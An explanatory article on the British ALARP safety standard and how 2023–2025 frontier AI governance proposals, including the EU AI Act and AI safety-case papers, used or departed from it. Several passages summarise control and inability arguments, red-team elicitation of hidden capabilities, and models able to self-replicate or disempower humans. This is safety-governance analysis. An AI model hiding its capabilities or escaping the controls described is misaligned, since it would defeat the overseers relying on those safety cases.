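# "As low as reasonably practicable" in proposals for governing frontier AI, 2023–2025

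## What "reasonably practicable" requires

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is a standard in British safety law that requires those who create a risk to keep reducing it until the burden of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. British regulators apply it to factories, railways, chemical works and nuclear power stations. Between 2023 and 2025, academics, think tanks, public bodies and legislators proposed safety rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Some adopted ALARP or discussed it as an option, and others chose a related standard, such as the "reasonable care" that American courts expect.

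The standard is attractive partly because it sets a goal and leaves the method to the firm. *Ways of Working* (2025), the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's guidance for the nuclear industry, calls this type of regulation technology-neutral and enduring, because nobody has to rewrite detailed rules whenever the technology changes. But a firm cannot look up whether it has done enough, and nuclear companies told the department that they found it hard to decide when "enough evidence is enough".

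### The duty in statute and in court

Section 2(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to protect the health, safety and welfare of employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act together with local authorities, treats SFAIRP and ALARP as one test. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff, the choice between the two terms matters only in formal legal documents.

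The Act also protects members of the public whom an employer's business may affect. In 1993 the Court of Appeal held, in a case against the trustees of the Science Museum, that "risk" in the section on the public means the possibility of danger rather than actual danger. An employer can therefore break the law without anyone getting hurt. HSE cites the ruling in its *Principles and guidelines* for inspectors.

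The leading decision on what "reasonably practicable" means is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949, before the 1974 Act. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, an underground passage that miners use to reach their work. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a case summary from a legal advice charity, explains that an owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the breach, and that an employer prosecuted under the 1974 Act carries the same burden.

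Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice that the precaution would involve, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave the precaution out only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should weigh less as the risk grows.

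An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours a measure if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, the firm must adopt the measure unless its costs *grossly* exceed its benefits, so a precaution can be compulsory even when it costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. HSE admits that it has no formula for the cases in between. It infers from Tucker's remark that the higher the risk, the further costs must exceed benefits before a firm may reject a measure, but it concedes that no authoritative case law deals with the question.

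HSE is more definite about which costs a firm may count. Its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* allows the costs of installing, operating and maintaining the measure, training staff, and any shutdown needed solely to put the measure in place. The firm must deduct whatever the measure saves it. It may count permanently lost production, but if production is only postponed (for example, when oil stays in the field during the work), it may count little more than the interest. It may not count costs that fall on other people. HSE also ignores the firm's size and ability to pay, so that it treats all firms equally.

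These rules would have some awkward consequences for an AI developer under the duty. A start-up could not argue that it was unable to afford a safety measure. A developer that delayed a release could probably count the revenue as lost rather than postponed, since a model goes out of date whether or not anyone is using it. But it could not count the benefits that customers would miss in the meantime, because that loss falls on other people. The argument that a less careful competitor would take the business anyway resembles one that HSE rules out for the railways. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the fullest statement of its approach, a rail operator who raises fares need not consider whether some passengers will switch to cars and die on the roads, because the operator does not control that choice.

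A firm that meets the duty may still have accidents, because only stopping an activity removes its risk altogether. Inspectors can require a safeguard only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE's list of common fallacies about ALARP includes the beliefs that meeting the duty prevents all accidents and that inspectors can insist on every conceivable safeguard.

### The three bands

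The weighing test alone sets no upper limit on risk. If every available precaution against a terrible risk were ruinously expensive and did little good, the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the test would require none of them and the activity could continue. HSE closes this gap with its tolerability of risk framework, drawn as a triangle with three bands.

| Band | What follows | HSE's guideline: yearly risk of death to an individual |
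|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | The activity may not go ahead, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep it | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers; above 1 in 10,000 for the public |
| Tolerable | The activity may go ahead if the operator assesses the risk properly, keeps what remains of it ALARP and reviews it from time to time | Between the other two bands |
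| Broadly acceptable | HSE does not usually demand further measures | Below 1 in 1,000,000 for both |

The upper boundary is the limit of tolerability, and no cost-benefit analysis can justify a risk above it. Below the lower boundary, the regulator stops pressing for further measures, but employers still have a legal duty to take any that are reasonably practicable.

HSE has a separate limit for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not hold even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Anyone applying it to AI would need a new argument for it.

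In practice, risks rarely reach the upper limits. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 21,438 for construction workers and 1 in 388,565 in the service sector, so both industries fell in the middle band, where ALARP applies. HSE also describes the upper and lower limits as guidelines that should be applied with common sense and that public concern can override. The yearly risk of death from domestic gas was 1 in 1,510,000, below the lower limit, but HSE still took firm enforcement action against landlords who skipped safety checks.

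HSE built the framework by combining simpler rules, each of which it considered inadequate alone. An equity-based rule gives everyone the same maximum exposure to risk, but it tends to rest on unrealistic worst cases. A utility-based rule compares the costs of a precaution with its benefits, so it permits any risk, however high, if reducing it would cost more than the benefits are worth. A technology-based rule requires "state of the art" controls in all circumstances. HSE objects that this would make furniture makers install the equipment that keeps pharmaceutical factories clinically clean. The proposals for AI use the same kinds of rules. A risk threshold, meaning a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, serves as the equity-based rule, and several texts ask for state-of-the-art safeguards.

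### Good practice

For most workplace hazards, inspectors compare a firm's precautions with "relevant good practice", and nobody performs Asquith's computation. HSE defines relevant good practice as the standards it has judged to satisfy the law when a firm applies them appropriately to the case. These standards come from Approved Codes of Practice (official codes with special legal status), government guidance, standards bodies and trade associations. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the machine must have one, however briefly anyone uses it. A firm that prefers another method must show that it works at least as well, and HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a reason to do less than good practice requires.

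HSE distinguishes common practice from good practice, warning that even a universal practice in an industry may fail to reduce risks ALARP. It also says that if a few employers adopt an unusually high standard, inspectors should not enforce it against the others until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. Both warnings would matter for frontier AI, where a handful of companies account for most existing practice. A regulator could not automatically adopt their average practice, or the strictest company's, as the standard.

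For new technology, where there may be no established good practice, HSE expects the firm to follow whatever good practice does exist and then consider whether it could do more. If it could, HSE presumes that it will, subject to a comparison of risk and sacrifice from first principles. Common sense is often enough to make that comparison, but high hazards may need a formal cost-benefit analysis, which requires an estimate of probability. Where the probability is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the harmful event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. It also refuses to treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. The duty therefore still applies when nobody can quantify the risk, although it is then much harder to settle what the duty requires.

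### A worked example

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people. A new safety system would halve that chance for the plant's remaining 20 years.

The first step is to check the band. The risk lies below HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for accidents that kill 50 or more, so the plant may operate and the weighing test applies. (It is close, though. If one scaled the limit in simple proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 100 deaths would be exactly 1 in 10,000.)

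The system removes a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000. The expected number of lives it saves is therefore

1/20,000 × 100 people × 20 years = 0.1.

If a life is valued at £2 million, a system expected to save 0.1 lives has a benefit of £200,000. The disproportion factor is the multiple of the benefit at which cost becomes "grossly" disproportionate. If the factor is 10, the ceiling is £2 million. The operator must then install the system if it costs £1.5 million, seven and a half times the benefit, but may decline if it costs £5 million.

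The £2 million is illustrative. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, and stressed that the figure values a reduction in the risk of death and does not put a price on any actual person. The HSE checklist gives £1,336,800 at 2003 prices, and double that for deaths from cancer. Under its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE raises the value each year in line with real GDP per head, which it then expected to grow by around 2 per cent a year. Twenty years of such growth would bring the 2003 figure to about £2 million.

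The factor of 10 is at the top of the usual range. HSE considers anything higher unlikely, even for a major explosion. According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors started from the figures it had submitted to the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 3, the ceiling in the example drops to £600,000, and the £1.5 million system is no longer compulsory. Discounting lowers the ceiling less. At the effective rate of 1.5 per cent that HSE applies to future safety benefits, the original £2 million ceiling falls to about £1.7 million, so the operator must still install the £1.5 million system.

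The case against requiring the £5 million system is weaker than it looks. HSE notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a cost above the ceiling by less than that factor is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure, unless the operator has already used the most cautious values. Here the cost is only two and a half times the ceiling. If the true chance of the accident were 1 in 3,000 a year, the ceiling would rise to about £6.7 million and the system would become compulsory. The plant's risk would also exceed the limit of tolerability, so the operator could no longer justify it by weighing costs.

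In HSE's own example, a chemical plant could suffer an explosion that kills 20 people, permanently injures 40 and hurts another 300 less badly, with a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year over 25 years. HSE values the complete removal of this risk at £9,283, multiplies that by 10, and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend around £93,000. The sum is small for so many casualties only because the explosion is so unlikely. Whoever estimates the probability therefore largely decides how much the company must spend, and AI developers have no long accident record on which to base an estimate.

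### The argument about the duty in Britain

The British nuclear industry was complaining about ALARP while writers on AI were looking to it as a model. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) said in its interim report that how firms and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable" fosters risk aversion and adds cost and delay. Its final report followed in November 2025, and according to the official summary, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the taskforce wants the government, rather than individual regulators, to define the national standard for how much risk is tolerable. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, a commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon, Nail (2025) expects the proposals on proportionality to matter well beyond nuclear power and notes that the UK's highest court examined the gross disproportion test in 2011.

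The standard has not changed so far. *Ways of Working*, which the government published two days after the final report, adds no new requirements and restates for both sides that reducing risk so far as is reasonably practicable does not mean eliminating it at any cost. HSE announced in June 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, most of which date from 2001, but it does not intend to change the principles of the three-band framework. The dispute is over who sets the boundaries and how much evidence is enough, and both questions would arise immediately in a regime for AI.

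### Sorting the proposals for frontier AI

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. "General-purpose" excludes systems built for one job, such as reading X-rays. An unchanged model can stop being frontier AI when others overtake it.

The British duty fits frontier AI models imperfectly. HSE limits the duty to risks that the duty-holder can control or whose consequences it can mitigate. The operator of a chemical plant controls the site, but an AI developer may have customers all over the world, some of whom will use the model in ways the developer has forbidden. How far those uses count as the developer's own risk is open to dispute.

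Few of the proposals impose the duty in full. A text *adopts* it if developers would have to keep reducing risk until the cost of going further became grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A text *describes it as an option* if it presents ALARP as one possible risk acceptance criterion (a rule for when a risk may be accepted) and leaves the choice to someone else. The remaining texts *use a different standard*. A text can use the term ALARP and still belong in this last group if it lets developers stop as soon as costs exceed benefits, because that removes the bias towards safety that makes the British duty demanding.

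Four questions bring out the remaining differences:

1. What must the developer do? It may have to achieve a result, such as a risk below a stated level, or only follow a procedure, such as publishing a safety plan and keeping to it.
2. Does cost count? It may count fully, count only when it is grossly disproportionate, or not count at all.
3. Who judges whether the developer has done enough? In Britain inspectors form the first view and the courts have the last word. Under a voluntary commitment the developer may be judging itself.
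4. Who must prove what? If the developer has to show that its model is safe enough, missing evidence counts against release. If a regulator or a victim has to show that the developer did too little, the same gap works in the developer's favour.

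## 2023: the European argument over how far AI risk must be reduced

The European Commission's draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, would have banned a few uses of AI and put light transparency duties on others. Most of its rules were for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applications. Article 9 of the draft required the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to manage the system's risks.

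Article 9 applies to a frontier model only when someone builds the model into a high-risk system. The adopted Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes them in detail. But the dispute over Article 9 set ALARP against a rival standard in an actual AI bill.

### The Commission's draft

Article 9(4) of the draft required that the residual risk, from each hazard and overall, be "judged acceptable". It also required the provider to ensure the "elimination or reduction of risks as far as possible through adequate design and development". For any remaining risk, the provider had to add controls where appropriate, inform users and, if necessary, train them. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) gives the example of a language model that produces toxic text. The provider would first train the model further to make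 such output rarer, and could then add a safety filter.

Article 9(3) required providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", including harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume that it has met the legal requirement the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

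Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, found these requirements vague but not very controversial, and did not expect them to change much. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), Fraser and Bello y Villarino, legal scholars at Australian universities, called the phrase "as far as possible" unworkable. The paper was published before the Commission, the Council (which represents the member states) and the European Parliament had agreed on a final text.

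### The case against "as far as possible"

According to this argument, the draft's duty to reduce risk, read literally, would have no obvious end, because a provider can always add another safeguard and the draft did not mention cost. Such a duty would also contradict the Commission's promise to limit the Act to the minimum necessary requirements.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a regulator could read "as far as possible" literally, because the Commission had already done so for medical devices. Article 9(4) of the AI Act closely follows the EU's medical devices regulation, which also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, but the Commission did not copy the regulation's definition of that phrase. Under the definition, manufacturers must do this "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", so they need not turn down the power of an electrosurgical unit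 until it stops working.

The Commission had also rejected ALARP by name. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, treated "as far as possible" as nearly the same as ALARP, which let manufacturers consider cost. The Commission objected in 2010. The standards body then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

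Manufacturers still had to decide when to stop reducing risk. The organisations that certify devices reported uncertainty about where that point was, and a trade article advised firms that wanted to consider the economic impact of risk to do so in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" risk management as evidence that a firm had reduced risks as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same to happen with AI, because Article 9(3) explicitly referred to the state of the art.

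Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider the term "state of the art" so vague that it is almost circular, because standards are supposed to reflect the state of the art but may also determine it. In medical devices, the term seemed to mean little more than current good practice in the industry, and AI practitioners looking for good practice would probably turn to the largest technology companies. Google had just announced that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, to keep up with OpenAI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino allow that Google may have been too cautious before, but they object that it changed its level of risk for commercial reasons, and that under the Commission's draft such decisions could end up setting the legal standard.

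The Commission's objection and the resulting change to the standard are on record, and they show that the literal reading was a real possibility. The evidence about how firms responded is much thinner: a paper from the certifiers' group, a few trade and consultancy articles, and advice from one industry trainer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite no data on whether devices became more or less safe after 2010.

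### Reasonableness, and ALARP as a "third way"

The Council and Parliament had both proposed changes that introduced a standard of reasonableness. The Council wanted to limit Article 9 to risks that were "most likely to occur" and that the provider could reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the first limit might be too narrow. It would leave a serious gap for catastrophic risks, because a catastrophe can be worth preventing even if it is very unlikely.

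They preferred Parliament's version of June 2023. Providers would have to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", and the residual risk would have to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved when relevant. Safeguards would have to be "appropriate and targeted", and providers would weigh them against the system's potential benefits.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino use negligence law to explain what "reasonable" means here. Common-law courts consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution costs and how much it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. The last factor explains why nobody sets the speed limit at 5 km per hour. Courts rarely calculate the balance, and mostly try to ensure that precautions are not obviously excessive or inadequate for the risk. A very small risk may require no precaution.

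That is weaker than ALARP, which requires a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it reduces. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that cost and risk reduction should not carry equal weight, and that doubts should be resolved in favour of precaution. Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" conveys some of this, but on its own it makes no allowance for cost, and it is workable only when read with the references to reasonableness elsewhere in the article. ALARP's gross disproportion test both limits the cost that must be borne and favours safety, so Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest ALARP as a "third way" between the Commission's wording and Parliament's.

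They add that, at least in some quarters, the permitted disproportion rises exponentially with the risk, which would suit AI because AI has a "fat tail" of unlikely but very grave harms. They cite HSE's guidance, which supports a factor that rises with the risk but gives no formula, so "exponential" is an overstatement.

Their article recommends Parliament's approach first, but also favours ALARP as a compromise "worth exploring". The Commission's draft and Parliament's amendments both use standards other than ALARP.

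### Would reasonableness demand more or less?

Read literally, "reasonably practicable" demands less than "as far as possible", since a provider that must do everything possible must do everything reasonably practicable and more. The claim that a reasonableness standard would protect the public better therefore depends on how "as far as possible" works in practice.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It could add any of three safeguards, none of which its competitors use, and each would prevent harm worth €40,000. Suppose also that a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at three times the benefit.

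| Cost of the safeguard | "As far as possible", read literally | "As far as possible", read as current industry practice | Ordinary cost-benefit test | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | Required | Not required | Required | Required |
| €100,000 | Required | Not required | Not required | Required |
| €1,000,000 | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

If Fraser and Bello y Villarino are right about what happens in practice, the phrase that looks strictest would require none of the three safeguards, while ALARP would require two. As HSE applies it, ALARP would also require the company to follow any recognised good practice.

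The weak point in the example is the €40,000 figure. HSE publishes a value for preventing a death, but there is no agreed value for an unfair job rejection, and the company would probably make the estimate itself. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that such judgements are political and that providers have an interest in resolving doubts in their own favour. They also grant that "as far as possible" has some symbolic force, as a signal that the regulator "will not tolerate cowboys". A reasonableness test that nobody outside the company checks could be looser than industry practice. This is why they want regulators with political legitimacy to issue guidance on acceptable risk, and affected groups to have a say in it.

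They point out that weighing risks against benefits can keep a system off the market if it remains too dangerous after every possible safeguard. This argument does not favour either side, because the Commission's draft separately required the residual risk to be acceptable and so could also keep such a system off the market.

Schuett gives this separate requirement more weight. In his reading, the provider identifies the risks, estimates them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are, it may document the decision and finish. Otherwise, it adds safeguards and reassesses the risks until they are acceptable. If they never become acceptable, it must stop developing and deploying the system. Article 9 did not state this last step, but Schuett considers it a logical consequence of the process.

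If Schuett is right, "as far as possible" mattered mainly for risks that were still unacceptable, and a provider under Article 9 of the draft could stop reducing a risk once it became acceptable. In this respect the duty would be weaker than ALARP, which still applies to risks that are already broadly acceptable.

Much would then depend on what level of risk counted as acceptable. Schuett borrows a definition from an international guide on safety standards, which describes acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". He interprets those values as a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, but adds that providers may also want to consider their own appetite for risk. Some questions remain open in AI ethics, such as how fair a system has to be. Until harmonised standards gave more guidance, he expected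 providers to use their own definitions or borrow popular ones. His reading therefore addresses the complaint that providers would not know when to stop reducing risk, but it largely leaves them to decide what level is acceptable.

### The adopted text

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, with the two tests moved to Article 9(5).

| Text | How far the provider must reduce risk by design | Test for the residual risk |
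|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | "as far as possible" | "judged acceptable" |
| Parliament, 2023 | "as far as technically feasible" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | "in as far as technically feasible" | "judged to be acceptable" |

The final AI Act adopted Parliament's position on technical feasibility but left out its word "reasonably". The legislators did not adopt ALARP, and the Act's standard differs from it because Article 9(5) has no test of gross disproportion.

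It is unclear whether the new wording is softer. Technical feasibility concerns what engineers can do at any price, so a strict reader could take the phrase to mean the same as "as far as possible". Its main advantage, according to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, is that the Commission has no record of interpreting it literally. A provider that wanted to argue that a measure costs too much would have to rely on other parts of the article. Article 9(4) of the adopted Act refers to "achieving an appropriate balance" in implementing the requirements, and Article 9(3) keeps the Council's limit to risks that the provider may reasonably mitigate or eliminate. Either might support an argument about proportionality, but neither defines when a cost is too large.

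The phrase "judged to be acceptable" also leaves open who judges. The provider does so first, because the duties in Article 9 fall on providers and most of them certify their own systems. Public authorities can then ask for proof. Schuett expected them to request a demonstration of conformity before imposing any fine, which under the Commission's draft could reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. In principle, missing evidence therefore counts against the provider, as it does in Britain. But a provider that follows a harmonised standard is initially presumed to comply, so the content of the standard matters a great deal.

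### The draft standard

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee on AI. The committee finished a draft on risk management, prEN 18228, in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The draft went out for formal comment in May 2026.

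The published draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for accepting risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Fraser and Bello y Villarino had feared that standards bodies, which have little experience of human rights and few members from civil society, would decide how much risk the public must bear. If the standard takes effect in this form, providers could instead choose their own level of acceptable risk, follow the prescribed process and be presumed to comply with the law. HSE, by contrast, publishes figures for the risk of death that it considers intolerable.

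The draft's definition of "state of the art" is almost word for word the one that Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised. The draft adds a note equating the term with what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice", which is close to what they said it would mean. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page that reproduces part of the draft, shows that the committee also took its definition of acceptable risk from the same phrase about the "current values of society" that Schuett used.

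The provider's discretion would have some limits. The draft describes consultation, including with people the system affects, as useful for setting the criteria, and an annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The annex distinguishes qualified rights, which others may lawfully interfere with under certain conditions, from absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit. ALARP would fit absolute rights badly, since it always weighs the cost of a precaution against its benefit.

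The text may still change. The Finnish standards association SFS (2026) took comments until July, but the German consultation announced in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) runs until 11 November 2026. iTeh lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few weeks before that date because the standards were late and many national authorities were not yet in place. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of a regulated product and needs outside certification. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers therefore have no obligation under Article 9 yet,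 and no authority has had occasion to decide what "technically feasible" means.

The same regulation also uses reasonableness in its ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. If a system was not intended for this but could foreseeably do it, the provider can comply by having "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently less likely. State-of-the-art safeguards that do not work would therefore not be enough, which answers part of the objection that Fraser and Bello y Villarino raised in 2023.

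The regulation could also bring back the definition that the Commission left out in 2021. It allows the Commission to limit the duties in Article 9 for certain products, including medical devices, if existing product law protects people at least as well. If the Commission does so for medical devices, makers of AI-based devices would mainly have to follow the medical devices regulation, which requires them to reduce risk as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk.

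## 2023–2024: safety cases and the demand that developers show their systems are safe

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system decides, at least at first, whether the system's risks are acceptable. In 2023 researchers began to argue that frontier model developers should also have to convince other people that the risks are acceptable before releasing a model.

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies published a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*. It proposed safety standards for frontier developers, including a risk assessment before release and scrutiny by outside experts. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues followed in October with a paper that *Science* published in 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The *Science* version put the burden of proof on developers, who would have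 to show that their plans kept risk within acceptable limits. It pointed to the safety cases that firms in other dangerous industries already write.

That left open what the proof should contain. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) objected that the white paper called only for evidence "informed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability". They asked what such evaluations assume and how a developer should combine them with other evidence.

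### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. The offshore oil and gas industry adopted it after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, and the construction industry followed for high-rise housing after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire. The regulator sets the goal, and the firm, which knows its own plant better, chooses how to meet it and justifies that choice. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024), nuclear and rail operators cannot get a licence until the regulator has approved their safety case.

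Buhl and colleagues wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Schuett, who had interpreted Article 9 two years earlier, was one of them. They divide a safety case into four parts and sketch each for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use:

- The *objective* states what "safe enough" means. In the sketch, the model must have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
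- The *argument* explains why the model meets the objective. Here it claims that the model lacks certain dangerous capabilities.
- The *evidence* supports each claim. It includes test results, a report from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, and the results of a consultation on where the limits for dangerous capabilities should lie.
- The *scope* says when the argument holds. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer must write a new safety case.

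To make a safety case, a developer that has followed every item on a list of best practices must also explain why following the list makes the risk acceptable. Buhl and colleagues also presume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, which is the burden of proof that Bengio and colleagues asked for.

The level of safety that a safety case must show depends on its objective, not its format. A developer could use the same four parts to argue that it had reduced risk to ALARP, that it had kept risk below a fixed numerical limit, or that its model was no more dangerous than a rival's.

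### A threshold without ALARP

Clymer and colleagues consider a system safe enough if the probability that it causes a catastrophe during a set period of deployment is below an acceptable threshold, "for example, 0.1%". They define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation of a specified severity, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement, which covers both a terrorist's misuse of the system and the system's own actions. They say the threshold should be lower for worse outcomes, and lowest for "total human disempowerment".

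Neither this definition nor their recommendations to regulators mention ALARP. Suppose a developer puts the risk at 0.09 per cent, and a cheap filter would halve it. The developer could release the model without the filter if it only had to meet a threshold, but ALARP would require it to install the filter.

The 0.1 per cent is lenient by the standards of British industry. If the deployment lasted a year, it would be five times HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people or more. The objective that Buhl and colleagues sketched seven months later is 10,000 times stricter. Both numbers are placeholders, and the wide gap between them suggests that nobody had yet worked out what the figure should be.

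Clymer and colleagues give more attention to how a developer could show it was below the threshold. They sort the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrate them with an analogy about a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Why the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant |
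| Control | The model could not cause one under the restrictions in place | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but reliably will not | The robber does not steal |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the model to be safe | The head of the security firm says so |

For an inability argument, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways the model or its users could cause a catastrophe. It then designs harmless proxy tasks, such as answering basic questions about bioweapons, that a model capable of causing the catastrophe should be able to do. The developer trains the model on human demonstrations of these tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out. If the model still fails the proxy tasks, it probably cannot do the dangerous ones either.

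That conclusion assumes that the extra training reliably reveals hidden abilities, but Clymer and colleagues say that researchers do not understand well when it does. Users may also find better methods than the red team did. The developer should therefore show a margin of safety, with the model failing even at much easier versions of the task. Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working once models could automate half of all cognitive work, because such models would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. None of the arguments they rated received the highest rating on all three of practicality, strength and usefulness for very powerful models.

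### Risk cases, soft guidelines and hard standards

A safety case can omit a danger, and its reviewers may not notice. Clymer and colleagues took this criticism from the engineer Nancy Leveson and from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would concentrate on how a system might fail.

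Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer submit a safety case, that independent experts submit a risk case against it, and that the two sides argue in person before the evaluators decide. They describe this as putting the AI system "on trial". Since the developer would usually have more money and staff, they suggest that regulators fund the experts who write risk cases, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the case against release as into the case for it.

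They also want regulators to publish *soft guidelines* on how they will assess safety cases, and to turn these into *hard standards* wherever possible. A hard standard is a specific requirement. In aviation, for example, a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles at a specified reliability. An AI equivalent might require a developer to secure a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft if the model can survive and replicate on the internet. The safety argument behind each hard standard should be explicit, so that people can check whether the standard still makes sense. Auditors would keep monitoring the system after release, and the regulator would revoke its certification if new evidence undermined the safety case.

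### Company use and government use

One of the two uses Buhl and colleagues propose for safety cases is self-governance, in which one team at a company writes the safety case, another reviews it and senior management decides whether to release the model. They recommend that developers commit not to deploy future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review. This puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to release the model, but the people judging the safety case work for the same company.

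A government could start by requiring developers to submit safety cases without giving officials the power to block a release, so that officials could learn to read them before having to rule on them. Later, a regulator could use safety cases to decide whether a developer had complied with a duty to manage risk, or to judge after an accident whether it had been negligent.

Alternatively, the regulator can write specific rules. Rules are usually public, cheaper to follow and easier to enforce consistently, but the regulator has to know what to put in them. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI better because the technology changes quickly, most of the expertise is inside the companies, and there are only a few developers, most of which can afford them. They admit that reviewing a safety case takes subjective judgement, which leaves room for undue favours to industry. They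 advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, but say developers should start writing them anyway, since the methods are unlikely to improve otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues mention ALARP once, in their discussion of objectives. They report that other industries commonly divide risk into three regions and require risks in the middle region to be "as low as reasonably practicable". They offer this as an example of how to set an objective, and do not recommend it for frontier AI. They explain it as a requirement that a firm implement "all reasonable mitigations", but leave out gross disproportion, so a reader could take it for an ordinary cost-benefit test. ALARP would also require information about the safeguards that the developer considered and rejected, including the cost and likely effect of each, and their sketch of a safety case has no place for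 it.

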